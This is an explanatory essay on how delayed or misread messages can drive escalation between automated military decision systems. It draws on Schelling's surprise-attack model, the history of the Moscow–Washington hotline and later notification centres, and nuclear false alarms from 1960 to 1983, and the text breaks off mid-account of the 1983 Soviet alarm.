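# Communication delays and misperception in crises between automated decision systems

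## How late and misread messages cause escalation

Rivals in a crisis depend on messages to warn, reassure and explain what a ship or an aircraft was doing. When a message arrives late or its readers misunderstand it, one side may respond to something the other never meant or did. Political scientists have studied this danger since the early Cold War. It has taken a new form as armed forces hand work to automated decision systems, software that detects, recommends or acts with little or no human decision at the moment of action. Such software can respond to a rival's move long before anyone can explain that move.

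In a hypothetical case, two states, North and South, are in dispute over a strait. One night South's network-defence software detects a burst of unusual traffic from a server in North. Following rules its operators wrote months earlier, it cuts the connection and sends commands that disable the server. The traffic came from a badly configured maintenance program. The server also relayed data from North's coastal radars. North's monitoring software detects a sudden loss of radar data during a tense week, classifies it as the start of an attack and puts missile batteries on alert, which South's satellites detect.

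*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that military AI can contribute to escalation nobody intended, through the interaction of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information. In a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This makes such escalation plausible, but one wargame can't show how often it would happen between real states. History is more reassuring. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tension between states many times.

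### Signals, commitments and kinds of escalation

A *signal* is a message or visible action meant to tell a rival what the sender intends to do. For example, shortly before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President William McKinley warned Spain in a speech to make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention.

A *commitment* is a threat or promise that its maker has made hard or impossible to back out of. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the example of someone who burns the bridges behind him as he faces the enemy.

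A *misperception* is a wrong belief about what a rival did, intends or can do. For example, in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, as the political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *War and Misperception* (1988).

Commitment makes misperception more dangerous. Jervis considers a confrontation in which both sides would rather surrender than fight. He argues that they can avoid war at the last minute as long as either side can still back down. War becomes possible once one side has irrevocably committed itself because of a mistaken belief. A software rule also commits a side to some degree, because it will run unless someone intervenes.

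Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is *deliberate* when a state knowingly intensifies a conflict because it hopes to gain, as Germany did in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. It is *inadvertent* when a state acts deliberately but does not intend or foresee the effect on its rival. As American troops moved towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them, but China entered the war. Escalation is *accidental* when it comes from an act that nobody authorised, such as a malfunction or an operator's mistake. German bombers hit London in error on 24 August 1940, British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped to bring on the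 Blitz.

Automation makes these categories slightly harder to apply. South's act was inadvertent because its software did what its operators had told it to do. If a bug had made the software disable the wrong server, the same act would have been accidental. North's alert is harder to classify because it was a deliberate response to an attack that was not happening. The remedy depends on the type of escalation. Threats may restrain a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but a government that does not know it is escalating needs information, and threats do nothing to restrain it.

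### How a message can fail

Even if South's officials work out what happened and send North an explanation, the explanation can fail in at least eight ways. Better equipment would prevent only some of these failures.

| Failure | In the invented case | What better equipment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The explanation arrives after North has fired | Speed up transmission, though not drafting or belief |
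| Lost | Jamming or a cut cable stops it | Provide spare routes and automatic receipts |
| Altered | Someone changes the text on the way | Reveal the change with cryptographic checks |
| Forged | A third party sends a false threat in South's name | Expose most forgeries with digital signatures |
| Sent without authority | A local commander promises a stand-down that the government never approved | Prove whose key signed, but not whether the government stands behind the words |
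| Misunderstood | North takes "the incident is contained" to mean that an operation succeeded | Help somewhat, through agreed wording and formats |
| Disbelieved | North suspects a trick to gain time | Very little, unless North can check the facts itself |
| Ignored | Officers in North are busy with the alert | Attract attention, but not make anyone give the message weight |

Engineers can do the most about delay, loss, alteration and forgery. Forgery may be getting worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that AI-generated disinformation could degrade the information that crisis communication depends on, but adds that AI tools for communication and early warning could offset or even reverse the damage if states deploy them in time. An attacker can also fake an event without tampering with any messages. Horowitz and colleagues point out that carefully made false data can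 cause a neural network to misidentify something with high confidence. Even a perfectly secure link would then accurately transmit a report of something that never happened.

The remaining failures lie mostly with the reader. McKinley's warning reached the Spanish government intact, but the government was less worried about an American declaration of war than about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so it read the speech with that in mind. According to Jervis, it dwelt on passages that McKinley thought minor and passed quickly over the paragraphs he thought vital. Senders seldom notice such misreadings because they tend to assume that their messages have been understood. The United States was surprised by Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because it had assumed Moscow knew that putting them there was unacceptable.

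A signal can produce the opposite of what its sender wanted. In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. The British concluded that the United States, not Japan, needed a warning, and became less willing to help. Jervis concludes in *Deterrence and Perception* that a policy has its desired effect only if the target perceives it as intended, and that governments rarely try to see their own actions as an adversary would.

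RAND judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A message may also never reach the software. If South's apology goes to a diplomat while North's software takes input only from sensors, the apology does not affect what the software does next. For reasons like these, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that states should agree on AI-compatible communication protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons.

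### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Even when a message arrives intact, fear can affect how the recipient responds to it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could drive two sides to attack when both would prefer peace. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other will shoot out of fear, that the other expects the same of him, and so on. A small initial danger therefore seems bound to multiply.

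In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A side that achieves surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Schelling then adds a probability, P, that a side will attack even though it should not, because it is irrational, say, or because somebody launches by mistake. Both sides know this number. Leaving its own lapses out of account, a side that holds back can expect

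(1 − P) − 0.5P,

while a side that attacks can expect 0.5(1 − P). Holding back is better as long as P is below one half. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth *h*, the condition is P < 1 − *h*.

The danger therefore either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty, and fear of the other side's fear does not raise it by degrees. If P is 20 per cent on each side, neither has reason to strike, and both know this and know that the other knows it. If P is 80 per cent on each side, both strike at once. If it is 80 per cent on one side and 20 on the other, the side at 20 per cent strikes in self-defence and its rival, expecting this, strikes too. Communication is useful here because, as Schelling notes, if the two could check each other's understanding, they could agree informally to hold back and neither would gain by cheating, provided that the basic risks were low enough and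 clear to both.

When both sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that its side fails to respond, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, so that its side retaliates against a rival who has done nothing. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. A side that grows more worried about surprise will therefore require less evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival is then in greater danger and usually has reason to require less evidence too, so the risk of war can rise through reasonable adjustments even though neither side has decided to start one.

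Whether the process settles depends on how strongly each side responds. For example, if a scare adds one percentage point to North's chance of attacking on a false alarm, and each side then adds half a point for every point the other adds, North's chance ends up about 1.3 points higher and South's about 0.7. If each side instead adds more than a point for every point the other adds, the rise does not stop by itself.

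Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but Schelling saw that an agreement to use them would be hard to keep, because neither side can inspect the key setting, which is how long the other will wait to be sure before acting. Software makes his objection stronger, if anything, since an operator can secretly change a threshold in seconds. He thought states might do better to make changes that rivals can observe, such as giving up some of their capacity for surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system.

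### When reassurance helps and when it invites attack

Unlike Schelling's players, real governments do not know what the other side wants, and Jervis describes two models of what follows. In the *spiral model*, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace, although their differences are bridgeable. Each relies on threats to stay safe, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the *deterrence model*, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight. It mistakes their compromises for weakness and pushes on until it meets resistance it did not expect.

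A message such as "we do not want this fight and are pulling back" calms a rival in the spiral model but can embolden one in the deterrence model. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, applies the two models to Israel's limited strike near Isfahan in April 2024, which followed an Iranian attack on Israel. Many of Israel's allies were relieved at the restraint, but Israel's national security minister called the strike "weak".

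Whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies depends on the rival's intentions, which may remain unclear even to historians with access to the archives. A run of hostile exchanges does not settle the question. Tension between Japan and the United States rose throughout the 1930s, but in Jervis's view this mostly revealed a real conflict over China rather than creating one. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* add that some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors. A state that knows it is testing its rival will read a concession as weakness, but one that believes it has been wronged may respond better to conciliation than to threats.

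Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, though with many exceptions. This is a reason to lean towards reassurance. He also advises governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their guess about the rival is wrong. A plain factual correction comes close to doing this. Saying "Our software disabled your server by mistake, and here are the logs" gives up no territory and withdraws no threat, so an aggressor has little to exploit. Asking North to stand down its missiles while it reads the logs is riskier, because an attacker would ask for the same thing.

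### Reaction time and correction time

Even a true, clear and believable correction can arrive too late to prevent damage. *Reaction time* is how long a side takes to respond to what it believes has happened. *Correction time* is how long it takes for one side to send a true explanation and for the other to receive, believe and act on it. Correction time divided by reaction time gives the number of times a side can react before the explanation has any effect.

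Suppose, for illustration, that each automated system reacts in 2 seconds and a correction takes 10 minutes to arrive. That leaves time for 300 reactions before the correction arrives. If people make the decisions instead and need 15 minutes each time, the correction arrives before they first react. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours, but the leaders made their decisions over days.

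The figure of 300 reactions is an upper limit. Software may run out of permitted responses after three steps, or repeat one harmless step, and people can undo some acts once they learn the truth. A faster communication line alone would lower this limit only slightly. Suppose that, of the 10 minutes, South's officials take 4 to draft and approve the message, transmission takes 1, and North takes 5 to believe it and halt its systems. Cutting transmission to one second still leaves time for 270 reactions. The 10 minutes also exclude the time South needs to discover its own mistake.

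Slowing the reaction does far more, but waiting is dangerous if the attack is real. A ship's defences cannot wait 15 minutes to respond to an incoming missile, but a government can wait if it is confident that its forces would survive a first strike. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), wanted strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the effect of AI on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces able to retaliate after an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of those forces to be the most tempted by risky automation, so the states most afraid of a first strike would have the shortest reaction times.

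Whether automation shortens the time for decision depends on what the software does. A system that *warns* reports a possible attack, one that *advises* recommends a response, and one that *acts* carries out the response. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) states that the military AI now in use is mainly decision-support systems, so the exchange at 2-second intervals represents a minority of cases. Faster analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to check an alarm.

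A person in the chain is a safeguard only if that person has time and grounds to disagree. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. Messmer also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had too little time to verify its recommendations. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists both brittle, opaque recommendations to planners and the speed of autonomous weapons among the feared causes of instability. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve each recommendation, 30 reactions can still occur in the 10 minutes, all with human approval.

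## The Moscow–Washington hotline and later notification centres, 1962 to 2026

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep more weapons out. Washington and Moscow had no direct line, so they bargained through embassies, the United Nations and, eventually, the radio.

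### How long the letters took in 1962

On 26 October, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) proposed a way to end the crisis. He wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed there. The telegrams and the State Department's document collection, *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, give the times of the exchange. The table converts these times to Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow.

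| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October, 9:43 a.m. | A messenger hands Khrushchev's letter to the American embassy in Moscow |
| Noon | The embassy dates its telegram containing the translation |
| 6 p.m. | The first section reaches the State Department |
| 9 p.m. | The last section arrives |
| 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes the letter to the White House |
| 27 October, 10 a.m. | Moscow radio broadcasts a second message from Khrushchev |
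| 8:05 p.m. | Kennedy's reply to the first letter leaves Washington |

Khrushchev's letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House. The embassy translated it before sending it, which explains some of the two and a quarter hours before the time marked on the telegram. The first section arrived six hours after that time, and the last section three hours later. A few words were missing from the sentence in which Khrushchev credited Kennedy with understanding what war entails.

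Kennedy had not yet answered the private letter when a second, tougher message came by public broadcast, with the added demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He was meeting his advisers and read the text out as it came in. The broadcast was far quicker than the letter, but everyone could hear it, and Kennedy complained that he now had no chance to talk privately to the Turks.

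The advisers had to guess why the two messages differed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that hard-liners in Moscow had published their preferred terms to block Khrushchev's private offer. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought the Soviets might be stalling. Kennedy remarked that Soviet proposals were coming so fast that they formed a kind of shield for continued work on the missile sites.

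Some basic facts had not reached Moscow either. American officials were discussing whether to stop a Soviet tanker by force when George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, to tell them. That afternoon Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error and that Soviet fighters had taken off. He decided not to publicise the mistake unless the Soviets did.

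A faster link would have helped, though it is hard to tell how much. Kennedy's answer, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), left almost 23 hours after the letter reached the White House. If the letter had arrived instantly and the reply had taken just as long, the reply would have left at about 8:30 a.m. on 27 October, ninety minutes before the second message, which Khrushchev might well have sent anyway.

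By the end of the crisis, both sides were improvising. Soviet ambassador Dobrynin told Moscow in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had given him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. On 28 October, President Kennedy answered another Soviet broadcast in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) before he had received the broadcast's official text.

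### The design of the 1963 link

Earlier in 1962, before the crisis, both governments had proposed better communication between heads of government, but as part of much larger disarmament plans, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history. After October they took up the idea separately. They signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the direct link on 30 August. Miller (2020) describes the memorandum as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries.

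The hotline has always carried text, not the voice calls shown in popular films. Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, gives two reasons. A written message leaves time to think, whereas a telephone call demands some immediate response, and a leader under pressure may answer badly or misunderstand what he hears. Engineers in the early 1960s also had no voice encryption that was both strong enough and fit to share with a rival. Text was slower than speech. The teleprinters managed 66 words a minute, so a letter of about 3,000 words, like Khrushchev's, would have taken some 45 minutes to send, still a small fraction of the eleven and a half hours his took.

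Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, to preserve the nuances of the original. So the United States sent four sets of Latin-alphabet teleprinters to Moscow, and the Soviet Union sent four Cyrillic sets to Washington. Translation took time. The American duty officer read each incoming Soviet message and decided whether it was urgent enough to translate aloud to the president over a secure telephone. Less urgent messages went to the White House in a rough written translation, followed by an official one.

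The two governments encrypted their messages with a machine that anyone could buy from a Norwegian firm for about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods. The machine combined each message with a tape of random characters as long as the message. The receiver needed an identical tape to recover the text, and operators destroyed each tape after use. Nobody can break this method if its users follow the rules, but it needs a constant supply of fresh tapes. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

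The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, and the memorandum required equipment for switching quickly between the two. This precaution was sensible because a Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

Operators could discover breaks in the link early because they tested it every hour, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd hours. Washington's first test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Moscow replied with a description of the setting sun, which the American operators could not understand at all, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. Later tests were poems, stories and other writing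 with no political content. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering magazine, credits the frequent tests and the radio circuit with keeping cable cuts from causing a crisis.

The engineers had paid less attention to how messages would get from the terminal to the leader. The memorandum obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but when the first Soviet message arrived in 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara found that the line ended in the Pentagon. He ordered a quick connection to the White House. A 1985 presidential directive guarded against unauthorized messages by requiring two people at every terminal to act together and the president to approve each message.

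Later changes mostly made the link faster and harder to cut. Two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, began operating in January 1978 and replaced the radio link, while the cable remained as a backup. Fax machines, added in the 1980s, let leaders send maps and photographs, which are useful in a dispute over a ship's position. Since 2008 the hotline has carried e-mail, with a separate chat function for the operators. Transmission is now almost instantaneous, so the remaining delay comes from writing, translating and deciding.

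### What the hotline did in 1967 and 1973

The hotline's first real test was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. At 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, Washington received a message from the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who wanted both powers to work to end the fighting. Most of the nineteen transmissions that followed concerned the intentions and movements of the American Sixth Fleet and the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which had come dangerously close to each other in the Mediterranean.

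Three messages concerned the *Liberty*, an American spy ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without this explanation, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the flights for American intervention in the war.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not halt its operations in Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also sent the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria as a visible signal. A ceasefire took effect that day. The exchange probably made each leader's position clearer to the other, but Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights, so the ceasefire is weak evidence that the hotline changed anyone's decision.

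The evidence from the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is weaker still. The two governments used the hotline again, but not for the most alarming Soviet message, a letter of 24 October in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that Moscow might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. Dobrynin read the letter over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The message was authentic and reached the right person quickly, but it immediately increased tension, and the United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces around the world.

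The State Department's history says the link has "proved its worth" and cites both wars. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?* finds no evidence that the hotline ever averted a nuclear conflict. Both judgements can be true. The hotline plainly helped the two sides explain what their fleets were doing, but showing that it prevented a war would require knowing what Johnson and Kosygin would have done without it. They also had ambassadors, and both had reasons to avoid a clash. Leaders also choose when to use the line, and Electrospaces lists two dangerous episodes in which nobody did: a false alarm at an American warning centre in 1979 and a NATO exercise in 1983 that worried Moscow. Jimmy Carter used it to send Brezhnev a personal message, which the Soviets considered improper.

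### Explaining an event before it happens

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. The two governments also agreed on rules and advance notice to prevent misperceptions. If the explanation comes a day before the event, the time needed to correct a misperception hardly matters.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, after their warships and aircraft had spent years harassing each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Captains who followed these rules spared the other crew from having to guess whether an aimed weapon meant a real attack. The agreement also set out signals for announcing manoeuvres, and called for several days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft and for regular meetings at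 which naval officers could review incidents.

In 1982, members of Congress proposed a centre for routine nuclear messages, and the Reagan administration created it in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Soviet Union set up a matching centre in Moscow. These Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange notices in standard formats around the clock, and their staff don't negotiate. The centres were meant to supplement the hotline, which remained the channel for leaders in a crisis.

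Under an agreement of May 1988, each side must use the centres to announce any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. In February 2026, TASS quoted Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, as saying that warning systems can then assess the launch beforehand and simply track it, with less risk of mistaking a test for an attack. However, the notice has to reach the radar operators, and in 1995 a Norwegian notice about a research rocket did not.

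New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. The treaty had its own system of notices about each side's forces. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 of them before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the San Antonio Observer. The obligation to send them ended with the treaty.

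The hotline survived the end of New START, as did advance notice of ballistic missile launches, because a separate 1988 agreement covers those notices. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Russian officials had reiterated their commitment to launch notification and nuclear crisis communication. This is good evidence of policy, but it does not show that either side has sent every notice on time.

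Extending the arrangement has been harder. The United States proposed launch notices and a crisis link among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five had not agreed to them by May 2026. In July China reportedly gave Washington little warning of a submarine missile test. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

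### An accidental missile and a quiet telephone line

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed no one. India and Pakistan had agreed to announce missile tests in advance, but the agreement covered only ballistic missiles (The Express Tribune, *India's 'errant' missile and Aman Ki Asha*). Extending it to cruise missiles would not have helped, because nobody can give advance notice of an accident. Pakistan needed a call as soon as India knew what had happened, and the two armies had a hotline for making one.

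It is unclear whether India made that call. Pakistani officials complained of more than 24 hours of silence, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, discusses a press report in which an unnamed Indian source claimed that India had contacted Pakistan well before the Pakistani military's press conference on 10 March. CASS objects that the source would not give the time of the contact or the rank of the official, and that India's public statements didn't mention it. CASS is not a neutral party, but its objection is fair. India could settle the matter by publishing the time of the call and the names of the offices involved.

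Pakistan meanwhile had to interpret the missile by itself. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. If this account is right, Pakistan decided against retaliating without a correction from India. An automated system with a rule to answer any incoming missile would have retaliated unless its designers had allowed for an accident.

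India's first public explanation was also incomplete. On 11 March it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). In August an Indian inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). Investigations take months, so a government can seldom give the full cause in an early message, but it can still say that the launch was unintended and that no second missile is coming, which is what the other side most needs to know.

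The United States and Russia opened a new military "deconfliction line" on 1 March 2022, a few days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to keep their forces from clashing by mistake. It connects the American military's European headquarters in Stuttgart with the Russian defence ministry. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the Russians picked up when American officers tested it, according to The Moscow Times' *US, Russian Militaries Set Up Deconfliction Line* (2022).

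By 28 November 2022, the United States and Russia had used their military hotline once outside routine tests, an American official told Reuters (*U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*). The Americans called to express concern about Russian military operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The official did not reveal the date of the call, and Reuters had few details of the incident that prompted it. Neither side used the line when a stray missile landed in Poland that November, according to the same report in The Jerusalem Post, although an explosion on NATO territory might have led to a wider war.

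One call in nine months is poor evidence either way. The line may have had little to do because American and Russian forces mostly kept apart, or because officials preferred other channels, though apparently not the leaders' hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* found no public sign that the hotline was used during the war. The American institute is also behind CATALINK, a proposed crisis network for several nuclear powers. Broader military contacts had lapsed in late 2021, and the two countries agreed to resume them at a high level only in February 2026 (Defense One, 2026).

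## Nuclear false alarms, 1960 to 1995

A hotline is useful only when someone knows there is something to explain. During a false alarm, one country may have a few minutes to discover that its own equipment is wrong, and its rival may not know that anything has happened. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two American senators, reports that an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target and that a missile from a nearby submarine takes less.

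Five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 have become the standard cases. Each time, people recognised the error before anyone fired a weapon. Declassified memoranda cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute, but the account of the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes largely from one officer's memories.

### The moon over Norway, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The radar reported the attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). Planners expected Thule's radar chain to give at least 15 minutes' warning (Air Defense Command, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*).

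The radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* recounts that NORAD called Greenland to have the equipment checked. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular-history site Today I Found Out, says that NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, also asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader. The source is weak, but the question was a good one because Khrushchev's location made an attack less likely regardless of the radar data.

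According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, officers quickly understood that the report was false, though it is uncertain how many minutes passed. There is no sign that anyone approached the Soviet delegation in New York.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered NORAD's live display. NORAD investigated for four months and could not reproduce the failure, although accounts usually say that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the air force chief of staff that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

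NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon's command centre then convened a *threat assessment conference*, an emergency call among senior officers. The next level of call would bring in the president. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the satellites and radars. Within 60 seconds they saw that this data did not match NORAD's. For example, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but working radars detected none.

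The conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation, which Odom (1979) prepared for President Carter's attention in *NORAD False Alarm*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment, so the two figures may have different end points. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

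Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better information, though he also had a reason to be reassuring. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on the memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

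In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, told a famous story as Zbigniew Brzezinski's own recollection. In it, William Odom, a White House military assistant, woke Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles. Odom then called again to cancel the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter. The date, at least, is doubtful. Officers recognized the November 1979 display as false so quickly that there was little time for a series of calls. The story may fit June 1980 better, when an alarm came in the early morning and Odom listened to the conference.

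The hotline was not used, so the Soviet leadership probably learned of the alarm from American newspapers. On 14 November Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reports that top American leaders had not known of the warning at the time especially worried him, and Carter complained about this too. The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A mid-level official delivered the reply on 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, and Moscow answered that it was not satisfactory. The National Security Archive documents show that Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had found the reply's wording gratuitously insulting.

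Brown had assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers would prevent a repetition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more incidents, on 5 and 6 March 1980, in which test data was mistaken for real data. The second happened because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. For that test, NORAD had notified everyone involved 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so staff recognised the mistake at once.

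### A 46-cent chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

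The first failure, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second, on 3 June, began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the times.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
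| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers were suspicious from the start because no satellite or radar had detected a launch and different command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Brown told Carter in a second memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

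Ending the alarm took ten times as long. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was convened. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The recipients of the correction believed it, but it did not stop an action already under way.

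Carter saw a fact sheet on the incident two days later, according to Brzezinski (1980). On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and it recurred. A program NORAD had installed to catch the fault failed to do so, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Officers dismissed the warning more quickly this time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD stopped using attack messages to test its lines and added a screen showing what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Ten days after the second June alarm, the Soviet ambassador asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about the incidents. Muskie replied that human judgement was the safeguard against a false signal leading to war.

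### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. According to UPI (2019), the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glow of rocket engines. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

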